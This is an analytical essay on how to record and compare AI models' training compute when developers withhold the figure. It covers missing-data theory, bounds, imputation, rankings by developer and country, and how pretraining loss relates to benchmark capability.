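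The gap is larger when models are weighted by use. Luccioni and colleagues looked at May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, and found that models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the tokens.

### Why developers withhold the figure

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data out of the GPT-4 Technical Report of March 2023, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later.

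Developers may withhold compute figures for competitive reasons. Rivals who know how much compute a model took can judge whether its quality came from a bigger run or from better methods. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in computing may see it as a core advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. They also point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage developers from describing their training data. If a developer withholds the size of its dataset for legal reasons, outsiders can't calculate the compute, even if the developer wouldn't mind them knowing it.

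Security is another reason companies give for withholding information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google gave it for some of their non-disclosure, though not specifically for compute. The argument seems weaker for a compute total than for details of a model's design or of how a company protects its weights. Knowing that a training run took 3e26 FLOP doesn't tell a rival how to repeat it or help a thief steal the weights, and disclosing only the power of ten would reveal even less.

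According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Of the 23 developers contacted, ten neither submitted a report nor received a score. One said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company serving businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

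None of these pressures makes disclosure impossible. Of 13 scored companies, only IBM and the business software company Writer stated the compute of their final training runs. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's choice matters more than market conditions. But IBM and Writer had less to lose. IBM put the final pretraining run for its model at $2 million, and Writer spent about $6 million on compute. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, those sums buy about 1.4e24 and 4.2e24 FLOP, both less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Their example is therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer could disclose as much without losing anything by it.

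### Whether the figures are missing at random

In "Inference and Missing Data" (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused values to be missing. The answer depends on what determines the chance that a value is missing, and statisticians now distinguish three cases. In the table, C is a model's training compute and X is the information recorded for every model, such as its developer, its release date and whether its weights are public.

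| Case | The chance that C is missing | Example | Effect of dropping the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Is the same for every model | A computer fault wipes cells by chance | Less precision, no bias |
| Missing at random | Depends only on X | Closed developers withhold figures for large and small models alike | Bias, which adjusting for X can remove |
| Missing not at random | Depends on C, even among models with the same X | Developers withhold figures for their largest runs | Bias, which adjusting for X cannot fully remove |

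The term "missing at random" is misleading. Data can fit the definition even when some groups have far more missing values than others, as long as, within each group, whether a value is missing is unrelated to what the value is.

Compute figures are not missing completely at random. In Costa's sample, all 19 gaps are among the 27 closed models. If each of the 62 models had been equally likely to lack a figure, the chance of every gap falling among the closed models would be about one in two billion. The way Costa chose models may explain part of the split, but in the much larger set of notable models, the gaps among the newest leading models are just as hard to explain by chance alone.

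If the figures were missing at random in Rubin's sense, an analyst could correct for the gaps by weighting the known ones. Closed models make up 44% of Costa's sample but only 19% of the models with a figure, so counting each of the eight closed models with a figure about 3.4 times would restore the balance. But none of the closed models from 2026 had a figure, so the analyst would have to assume that older closed models represent them. That would be a poor assumption, because the leading developers' compute is growing about fivefold a year.

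There is also good reason to think the figures for recent closed models are not missing at random. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed least about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, took the most compute. Developers probably have a stronger competitive motive to withhold the figure for a larger run. Laws with compute thresholds may give them another motive, since publishing a figure above 1e25 would settle whether a model crosses the threshold, which a developer might prefer to leave open. Costa calls the missing data "unlikely to be ignorable", which in Rubin's terms means that an analysis has to model why the figures are missing as well as the figures themselves.

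The evidence has a weakness, however, because the large models are mostly also the closed ones, the recent ones and the ones from a few rich companies. Size could be related to secrecy only because those companies are secretive about everything they make. In that case, the figures would be missing at random once the analyst took account of the developer. Outside estimates may also make the largest closed models more likely to have a figure than the middling ones. Epoch AI has more reason to estimate the compute of a model that might set a record than that of a minor release, and a very large training run leaves traces, such as a new data centre visible from space.

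The data alone cannot show whether compute figures are missing at random, because the deciding evidence is in the missing values. For closed models from the last few years, it is safer to assume the figures are not missing at random, since wrongly assuming they are gives a biased answer that looks corrected. For older academic models, most gaps probably exist because papers didn't mention compute and staff lacked time to estimate it, so adjusting for the year and type of model may be good enough.

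### Silence as a sign of size

Some readers may object that "unknown" is too cautious. They might argue that if developers are most secretive about their largest models, a missing figure is a sign that a model is large, and the model belongs in the top bucket.

A developer's silence about training compute can be evidence that a model is large, but its strength is limited. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent developer's model is large equals the probability before considering silence, multiplied by the share of large models whose developers are silent, divided by the share of all models whose developers are silent. The share among large models can't exceed 1, so silence can multiply the original probability by at most 1 divided by the share among all models. This limit falls as silence becomes more common.

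In the 2025 index, 11 of 13 companies did not state the compute of their final run. In that group, a missing figure could raise the probability that a model is large by a factor of at most 13/11, or 1.18. If an analyst thought that 20% of such models were above 1e26, learning that the developer had not stated the compute could raise that estimate to no more than 24%. About half of notable models have no figure, so among them a missing figure could at most double the probability. It would double only if every large model lacked a figure, but Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra all have one.

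In a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose 20% of models are above 1e26, 80% of those have no figure, and 40% of the smaller ones have none. Then 16% of all models are large and without a figure, and 32% are smaller and without one. A model without a figure therefore has a one in three chance of being above 1e26. That is well above the 20% for all models, but putting the model in the top bucket would still be wrong two times out of three.

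Many developers don't disclose training compute for models that are probably not huge. AI21 Labs stopped giving a figure after disclosing one of only 6e23. Midjourney, which makes image models, and Mistral AI scored no points for the resources behind their models in the 2025 index, and neither is known for training runs on the scale of OpenAI's or xAI's. A developer may even stay silent because its model is small. Following work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, economists have argued that buyers should suspect a seller who withholds a checkable fact, because sellers with good news would publish it. By that reasoning, silence suggests a small training run when a large one would be a selling point, but it suggests a large run when disclosure would bring legal duties or reveal a strategy to rivals.

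The objection is more convincing for a particular model. If a company has already passed 1e26, it is reasonable to think that its flagship with undisclosed compute is also above 1e26. But most of the evidence is the company's record, its chips and the date, and the company's silence adds little. Such evidence may justify recording a bound or an imputed value, with the reasons beside it, but it doesn't justify a rule that moves every unknown model to the top bucket. It is also a further reason not to record 0, which would put the models most likely to be large in the bottom bucket.

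## What can be recorded when there is no figure

When data are missing, stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. The economist Charles Manski called this trade-off the "law of decreasing credibility". For a model without a compute figure, entering "unknown" requires the weakest assumptions, and entering a single number as fact requires the strongest.

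### A separate class

Recording "unknown" requires no assumption about a model's size. The entry can be wrong only if the analyst missed a published figure, so it helps to add the date of the last search.

Recording only "unknown" discards whatever people do know. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and a student's weekend project would get the same entry if neither had a figure, even though o3 is clearly larger. For the same reason, "unknown" works badly as a group in an analysis. An average test score for the group would combine flagship models whose developers keep compute secret with small academic models whose authors forgot to mention it, and the average would change with the proportion of each.

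### Bounds

A bound can record some of what is known about a model's training compute when there is no exact figure. It may be one-sided, such as "above 1e25", or two-sided, such as "between 1e25 and 1e26". It assumes only that the evidence for its limits is sound.

Statisticians call a value "censored" when they know only a bound on it. The standard example is a medical trial that ends after five years with some patients still alive. Those patients are known only to survive more than five years, and an analyst who dropped them would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Chemists know only an upper bound when the amount of a pollutant is too small for their instruments to detect. Many of them used to record such amounts as half the detection limit. In 2006 the statistician Dennis Helsel called this "fabricating data", because the invented values can create false patterns and hide real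 ones.

An analyst can use censored values without guessing the exact figures. Suppose the logarithms of compute follow a bell curve, with density f and cumulative share F. A model whose logarithm x is known contributes f(x) to the likelihood, which measures how well a curve fits the data. If the logarithm is known only to be below b, the model contributes F(b). If it is known only to be above a, the model contributes 1 − F(a), and if it is known only to be between a and b, F(b) − F(a). The best curve maximizes the product of all the contributions.

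Of the ten models listed earlier, six had figures and four (A, B, C and D) had none. Suppose the analyst learns that A used less than 1e26 FLOP and B used more than 1e25. A curve fitted to the six figures alone has a geometric mean of 4.9e25 FLOP and predicts that 33% of such models are above 1e26. Adding the two bounds lowers these estimates to 4.7e25 and 31%. With no bounds on C or D, the analyst is still assuming that they resemble the rest.

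This method also assumes that the reason for the censoring is unrelated to the value, apart from the bound itself. That is doubtful for AI models, because developers choose which bounds to publish. A company may announce that one model is below a legal threshold and say nothing about another that is above it.

A 90% range is not a bound in this sense, since the true value should lie outside it one time in ten.

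### Epoch AI's entries without a number

In 2024, Epoch AI listed 94 models as "unconfirmed", meaning that they were probably trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. These models have a lower bound but no figure. Another 127 listed models were known to be above 1e23 FLOP, so the total above that level was between 127 and 221. The lower bound for each unconfirmed model is a judgement, and if one in ten was wrong, the total was about 212.

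The institute's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 has similar entries for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four have the grade "Speculative" and no number. Epoch AI gives these reasons:

| Model | Why there is no number | Why it is probably above 1e25 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | Extra computation at the time of use raises their scores | Probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o; OpenAI's hardware |
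| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | Probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro; Google's hardware |
| GPT-4.1 | None stated | It outperformed GPT-4.5; OpenAI had more hardware by then |

The reasons vary in strength. The figure of 1.6e25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the comparison model, was imputed from benchmark scores. Such estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, so the true figure could be below 1e25. An equally capable successor might also have needed less compute, because training methods improve. The same objection applies to GPT-4.1, so the hardware is better evidence for both.

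The case for o1 and o3 has since become stronger. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on such disclosures, gives 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. If all three shared a base model, one would expect losses this close.

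Estimates for that base model differ widely. Epoch AI imputed 3.8e25 for GPT-4o. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model sizes on LessWrong, implies about 1.8e26 in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, and he thinks the same base model probably became o3. The two figures fall in different buckets, but "above 1e25" is right for o3 under either.

### Worst-case limits

Bounds on individual models give bounds on a whole group. The general method, which Manski developed from about 1990 onwards, is to calculate the answer twice, first with every missing value as low as it could be and then with every one as high as it could be. If h of n models are known to be above an edge and u more could be, the share above the edge is between h/n and (h + u)/n.

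Of the ten models, two are known to be above 1e26 (h = 2) and four more could be (u = 4), so the share above 1e26 is between 20% and 60%. The bound on A shows that it is not above 1e26, which lowers the upper limit to 50%. The bound on B doesn't change the range at 1e26, but it raises the lower limit at 1e25.

| | No bounds | A below 1e26, B above 1e25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 1e26 | 20% to 60% | 20% to 50% |
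| Share above 1e25 | 50% to 90% | 60% to 90% |
| Share from 1e25 to 1e26 | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| Median | 1.2e25 to 3.5e26 | 1.5e25 to 1.5e26 |
| Total, if no unknown exceeds 9.4e26 | 8.1e26 to 4.6e27 | 8.2e26 to 3.7e27 |

The third row does not change, because A and B could still both be in the 1e25 to 1e26 bucket or both be outside it. The analyst has to work out that row by counting models. Subtracting the first row's limits from the second row's would give 10% to 70%, but the share is at least 30%, because three of the ten models are known to be in the bucket.

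Without a cap on the size of unknown models, the total has no upper limit, so the last row also assumes that none of them exceeds the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The median doesn't need a cap, because one very large model can move it only a little.

These limits are certain to contain the true value if the figures and bounds are right, but they are often too wide to be of much use. The distance between them is the share of models that could fall on either side of the edge. Half of Epoch AI's notable models have no figure, so for a group like that the distance could be as much as 50 percentage points. The method gives no reason to prefer any value between the limits to any other, so the midpoint is not an estimate.

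### Spreading the probability

To say which values are more likely, an analyst has to assign probabilities. Suppose the analyst has a rough estimate of 2e25 for each of the four unknown models, with the confidence level that Epoch AI labels "Speculative". The bell-curve formula for confidence labels then gives the table's probabilities for C and D. For A and B, the analyst removes the part of the curve that the bound rules out and scales up the rest to total 100%.

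| Model | Below 1e25 | 1e25 to 1e26 | Above 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| C | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| D | 37% | 41% | 22% |

The last column adds up to 0.79 of a model. Including the two models already known to be above 1e26, the expected share above 1e26 is 28%. The expected share above 1e25 is 78%.

The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities, which are partly judgement. The errors may also be correlated. If C and D come from different developers, the chance that both are above 1e26 is about 5%. If one company trained both in the same way, that chance could be as high as 22%, because whatever makes the estimate for C too low probably does the same for D. The expected share would still be 28%, but extreme results would be more likely than the table implies.

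### Multiple imputation

A spread over buckets is enough for a share, but a sum or a trend over time needs numbers. Donald Rubin, whose three kinds of missing data appeared earlier, proposed multiple imputation for this in the 1970s:

1. Build a statistical model that predicts compute from what is known about each AI model, such as its developer, date and test scores.
2. Draw a random value for each missing figure from the range of predictions, within any bounds, and save the completed table.
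3. Repeat this to make several completed tables, or copies, allowing for uncertainty about the statistical model as well.
4. Run the same analysis on every copy.
5. Average the results, and use the differences between copies to measure the uncertainty that the missing figures cause.

With m copies, Rubin's formula for the total variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within a copy, from ordinary sampling error, and B is the variance of the results between copies. Suppose five copies of the ten-model table put 30%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 20% of the models above 1e26. The average is 28%, and B is 0.007. If the analyst is interested only in these ten models, there is no sampling error, so T is 0.0084 and the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Five copies keep the arithmetic short, and analysts now often use 20 or more.

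Most software for multiple imputation assumes that figures are missing at random, given the recorded information. That assumption is doubtful for recent closed models. To allow for this, the analyst can deliberately raise or lower the imputed values and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the rough estimates for A, B, C and D were all too low by a factor of three, the expected share above 1e26 would be 33% instead of 28%. If they were all too high by the same factor, it would be 24%. A conclusion that holds only if the share is below 30% would therefore depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

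### One best guess entered as fact

Each of the four models with unknown compute is most likely to be in the 1e25 to 1e26 bucket, so an analyst might enter 2e25 for each. The table would then show 20% of the models above 1e26 and 90% above 1e25. By the analyst's probabilities, and treating the models as independent, the 20% figure has about a 40% chance of being right and the 90% figure about a 21% chance. The chance that all four models are in their assigned bucket is about 6%.

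Four reasonable guesses make a poor table because each one leaves out the less likely possibilities, and all four do so in the same way. The expected shares were 28% above 1e26 and 78% above 1e25. The table with guesses instead shows the lowest share above 1e26 and the highest share above 1e25 that the bounds allow, and it doesn't mark either as uncertain.

Recording "unknown" or the worst-case limits would have been vague but correct, and multiple imputation uses the same rough estimates but shows their spread. The single guess needs the strongest assumption, that the missing figure equals the estimate, and readers of the finished table can't tell that this assumption was made. Anyone who copies the table will treat an invented 2e25 like a figure that Meta published. Arthur Dempster and Rubin warned in 1983 that imputation is "both seductive and dangerous", since it can lull people into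 believing that their data are complete.

A single number does little harm if its range and origin are recorded with it. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 comes with a range that shows the model may be on either side of 1e26, and copying only the number loses that information.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, and many took considerably less. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this had a competitive downside but thought the subject too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

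This is a bound on a group of models. "Most" means more than half, so if Anthropic had released ten models that year, at least six would be below 1e26. The possible share at or above 1e26 would narrow from 0–100% to 0–40%. The mention of models that pushed the frontier also matters, because without it the majority might have consisted entirely of small models.

McCandlish's post named no model, so it isn't enough to record "below 1e26" for any particular one. Almost immediately, backslashN (2026) gave a broader version of the claim in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, summarising it as applying to Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Nesov replied that it concerned most of the models released that year, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

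"Considerably less" doesn't give a number either. But McCandlish expected that lowering the legal threshold to 1e25, as Anthropic proposes, might bring more Claude models under regulation. That suggests some Claude models are between 1e25 and 1e26, but it doesn't show which.

The post also gave no counting method. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, which removes the largest doubt. It is still unclear whether they include the compute used for generating synthetic data or running a teacher model. Either could matter for a model just under 1e26, but probably not for one that used far less.

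Anthropic has an interest in the claim, since powerful models below 1e26 support the case for the lower threshold it wants. Outsiders can't check the figures. But a developer knows its own training runs, so its statement about the compute they used is better evidence than an estimate from chips or test scores.

An earlier bound from Anthropic was easier to use because it applied to a named model. In March 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is loosely worded, but it most naturally means that the model was below 1e26. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some of the leading Claude models of 2026 were not above 1e26, though a reader could reasonably have concluded from Anthropic's message that they all would be.

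### Nesov's revision

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with 3e26 FLOP. In response to McCandlish's post, Nesov considered what would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that.

| Input for Opus 4.x | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
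| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute | 3e26 | 7.3e25 (calculated from the first two rows) |

Nesov gave no new total. The last entry uses the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. At 60 tokens per parameter, a model with 450 billion parameters trains on 27 trillion tokens, which takes 7.3e25 FLOP. The same calculation reproduces the earlier 3e26. The hardware rows also fit, since half as many chips, each working at half the speed in the 16-bit format, perform a quarter of the operations.

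The revised inputs are one of many combinations that would fit. Nesov also wanted them to agree with an estimate of Anthropic's profit margin on serving the model. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so Nesov kept the margin the same by assuming that the chips serving it reach about 40% of their capacity, down from the earlier guess of 60% to 70%. Someone with a different estimate of Anthropic's margin would infer a different model.

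The revision also depends on which models McCandlish meant. Nesov thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 1e26, that Opus 5.0 was possibly below it, and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. The post doesn't confirm any of this, and it can't establish whether Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was below 1e26.

Pretraining loss offers some further evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on the same day as McCandlish's post, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心 gives losses of 0.250 for Fable 5 and 0.243 for Opus 5.5. Lower loss is better, so if compute were the only difference, Opus 5.5 would probably have had the larger training run. Nesov instead took its loss as a sign that Anthropic had found more efficient training methods, worth perhaps a threefold increase in compute. Either explanation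 could account for the lower loss, so the loss figures aren't enough to place either model in a bucket.

Nesov also cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6e27 to 1.5e27 FLOP, again by a factor of four. Estimates for one developer's models often share assumptions, so an analyst who had estimated compute for a dozen Claude models separately might have found all twelve estimates too high at once.

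### A record for each model

A useful record has fields for the value or bound, its source, the date of the evidence, the counting rule and the confidence. A notes field can hold evidence that is too weak or too general to support a value or bound.

| Field | Llama 3.1 405B | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value or bound | 3.8e25 | Above 1e25 | Below 1e26 | Unknown |
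| Source | Meta | Epoch AI's judgement | Anthropic, in a message to Mollick | None for this model |
| Date | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | March 2025 | Last checked December 2026 |
| Counting rule | Pretraining | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Confidence | High: parameters and tokens give the same total | Speculative | High, despite loose wording | None |
| Notes | Fine-tuning would add about 1% | Loss close to GPT-4o's | Epoch AI's range is 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 | Most 2026 Claude models are below 1e26; Nesov's inputs for Opus 4.x imply 7.3e25 |

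For a bound, "confidence" means the chance that the limit is correct, not how close the true figure is to it. Anthropic's upper bound on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is reliable, but it would also be true of a model trained with a thousandth of the compute.

In a spreadsheet, bounds need their own number columns. The copy of Epoch AI's data at DataHub has one column for a "lower bound estimate" and one for an upper. If only one bound is known, the other column stays blank, and if neither is known, both do. Another column should state whether each bound is a firm limit or the end of a 90% range, since "estimate" could mean either. An analyst who treats the ends of a 90% range as firm limits will calculate worst-case limits that are too narrow.

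New evidence should go in a new dated row, and the old row should be kept. If a table listed Opus 4.x at 3e26 and somebody typed 7.3e25 over it, a later reader might think that Anthropic had trained a smaller model, when only Nesov's guess had changed.

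## Comparing developers

Some developers disclose more about their training compute than others, so adding up the records by company or country may produce a ranking that reflects openness as much as compute use. Developers also get different results from the same number of FLOP, so even an accurate ranking by training compute can be a poor guide to capability.

### Which developers have figures

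In early December 2026, the seven highest compute estimates listed by Our World in Data were all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None were for Anthropic's models, although these compete with OpenAI's for the top test scores. Anthropic's models may have used less compute, as McCandlish's statement suggests for most of the 2026 releases, or its largest models may have no estimate. Chinese developers' absence is easier to interpret because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish parameter and token counts for many of their models. The resulting compute totals, such as 3.3e24 for DeepSeek-V3, are far below GPT-6 Astra's 9.4e26. ByteDance's models are closed, so their compute is harder to judge.

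Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, allows a count by developer.

| Developer | With a figure | "High-precision" figures | Without a figure | Largest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6.4e25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5.0e25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5e26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Chinese developers | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.6e25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
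| Meta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.2e25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.6e26 (Grok-3) |
| Others | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.1e25 (Mistral Large 2) |

Google's four models without a figure are Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3. OpenAI's are GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora. Every Anthropic and Chinese model on the list has a figure, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic was more open than Google. Epoch AI extrapolated from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make speculative estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It had a similar starting point for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini 1.5 Pro, but entered no number. A figure can therefore be missing because Epoch chose not to enter an estimate, as well as because the developer didn't disclose its compute.

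The quality of the figures is a better guide to how much a developer discloses. None of the eleven figures for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has the "High-precision" grade, while nine of the other fourteen do. The grade can overstate a developer's disclosure, since the figures for Doubao-pro and GLM-4 have it but use guessed inputs.

Leaving out models with no training compute figure changes the order of developers. Among models with a figure, Anthropic comes first with five, while Google, Meta and xAI have two each. Among all models, OpenAI comes first with eight, Google has six and Anthropic is third.

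Totals depend even more on single figures. The 25 figures add up to about 1.2e27 FLOP, of which Grok-3 accounts for 37% and OpenAI's models for 12%. Replacing the listed figure for GPT-4.5 with 2.6e26, the middle of Epoch AI's hardware estimate, would double OpenAI's share to 24%. That share would still exclude the four OpenAI models with no listed figure.

A partial disclosure may not be enough to place a model in a bucket. The Chinese news story *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips would reach 1e26 FLOP in about 29 days and 1e27 in about 290. Without the chip type and the length of the run, the number of chips fits more than one bucket.

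### Rankings that survive the unknowns

In a ranking by largest training run, filling in a missing figure can't lower a developer's position. Developer A therefore stays ahead of developer B if all of B's models have figures or upper bounds below A's largest known figure. A's own missing figures don't matter, because filling them in can't reduce its lead.

If we take the figures on the mid-2025 list at face value, Grok-3 gives xAI a safe lead over Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers, but not over OpenAI or Google, which each have four models with no figure. In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, but many of the newest leading models have no figure, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that it is the largest.

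The known figures are also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 1.9 times Grok 4's. Even if both estimates were accurate enough for the "Confident" label and their errors were independent, there would be only about a 75% chance that GPT-6 Astra used more compute.

In a ranking by number of models above 1e25, developer A is safely ahead of developer B if A's models known to be above that line outnumber B's known and possible ones combined. If the eight models with unknown compute could fall on either side of the line, OpenAI has between four and eight models above it, Google between two and six, and Anthropic five. None of these three is safely ahead of another, but OpenAI and Anthropic are each safely ahead of Meta and xAI.

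The United States has 18 models with figures and eight without, and China has four with figures. The United States leads whatever the missing figures are. China could overtake it only through the 22 further models that Epoch AI thought were below 1e25 but could not rule out, which include the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance. At least 15 of the 22 would have to be Chinese and above 1e25, and all eight American models without figures would have to be below it.

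Country totals also depend on how the analyst classifies companies that work in several countries. An Epoch AI table of test results lists the United Kingdom as the country for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Counting all of Google's models as British would remove two figures and half the blanks from the American count.

### Different results from the same compute

If one developer needs g times as much compute as another to reach the same level of capability, the other has a g-fold advantage in algorithmic efficiency, which is worth log10(g) buckets. A tenfold advantage offsets a difference of one bucket in training compute.

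Open-weight models give the clearest examples because their compute figures are reliable. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, compares the model with two others released in the previous five months. The scores are percentages on tests of broad knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA Diamond) and mathematics (MATH-500).

| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
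| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9e24 | 85.3 | 49.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8e25 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 73.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B are in the same bucket. Qwen was trained with 2.4 times as much compute but scored about ten points lower on science and mathematics. Llama was trained with more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and is one bucket higher, but it only tied DeepSeek-V3 on general knowledge and scored lower on science and mathematics.

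Llama and DeepSeek-V3 trained on similar numbers of tokens. Llama took more compute mainly because it uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small share of its parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 16 points higher than Llama on MATH-500. But DeepSeek also trained DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning examples from another of its models, R1, whose training compute is not in the 3.3e24 figure. Those examples probably helped most in mathematics, so the lead is a poor measure of pretraining efficiency.

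A developer's efficiency depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 1e25. An advantage measured between two developers' small models may therefore be a poor predictor of how their flagships compare.

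### Putting capability on one scale

Comparing closed models requires a common scale for their test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Their formula for a model's expected score is

score = S(a × (K − D))

where K is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It contains no information about compute, so researchers can use the results to study how compute relates to capability without the circularity of imputed compute figures.

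The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method on a more convenient scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at medium setting) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so ten points equal roughly eight months of progress at the frontier.

Small gaps between scores mean little. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A single score also doesn't show differences in what developers work on. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did the opposite. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1,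 but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

### Kaplan's data on loss and capability

Developers calculate pretraining loss on text the model has not seen. At each position, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Perplexity expresses the same quantity without the logarithm. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

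Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December 2026 with data on both companies' models. The table combines losses and index scores that 机器之心 reported with capability estimates from Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues used high reasoning settings for o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
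|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

The three Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but their scores rise by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores twelve points lower. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss measures only pretraining, and that much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

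Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch AI's with many internal benchmarks added, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. The estimates from Ho and colleagues put all seven models in the same order, so Anthropic's choices are unlikely to have created the pattern, although the two scales share some data.

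Two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of training compute. Better data or a better design can lower the loss without any extra FLOP, and reinforcement learning adds FLOP without affecting pretraining loss. Equal losses therefore don't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used equal compute. The evidence that they share a bucket comes from Anthropic's comments that each cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which suggests between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP for each.

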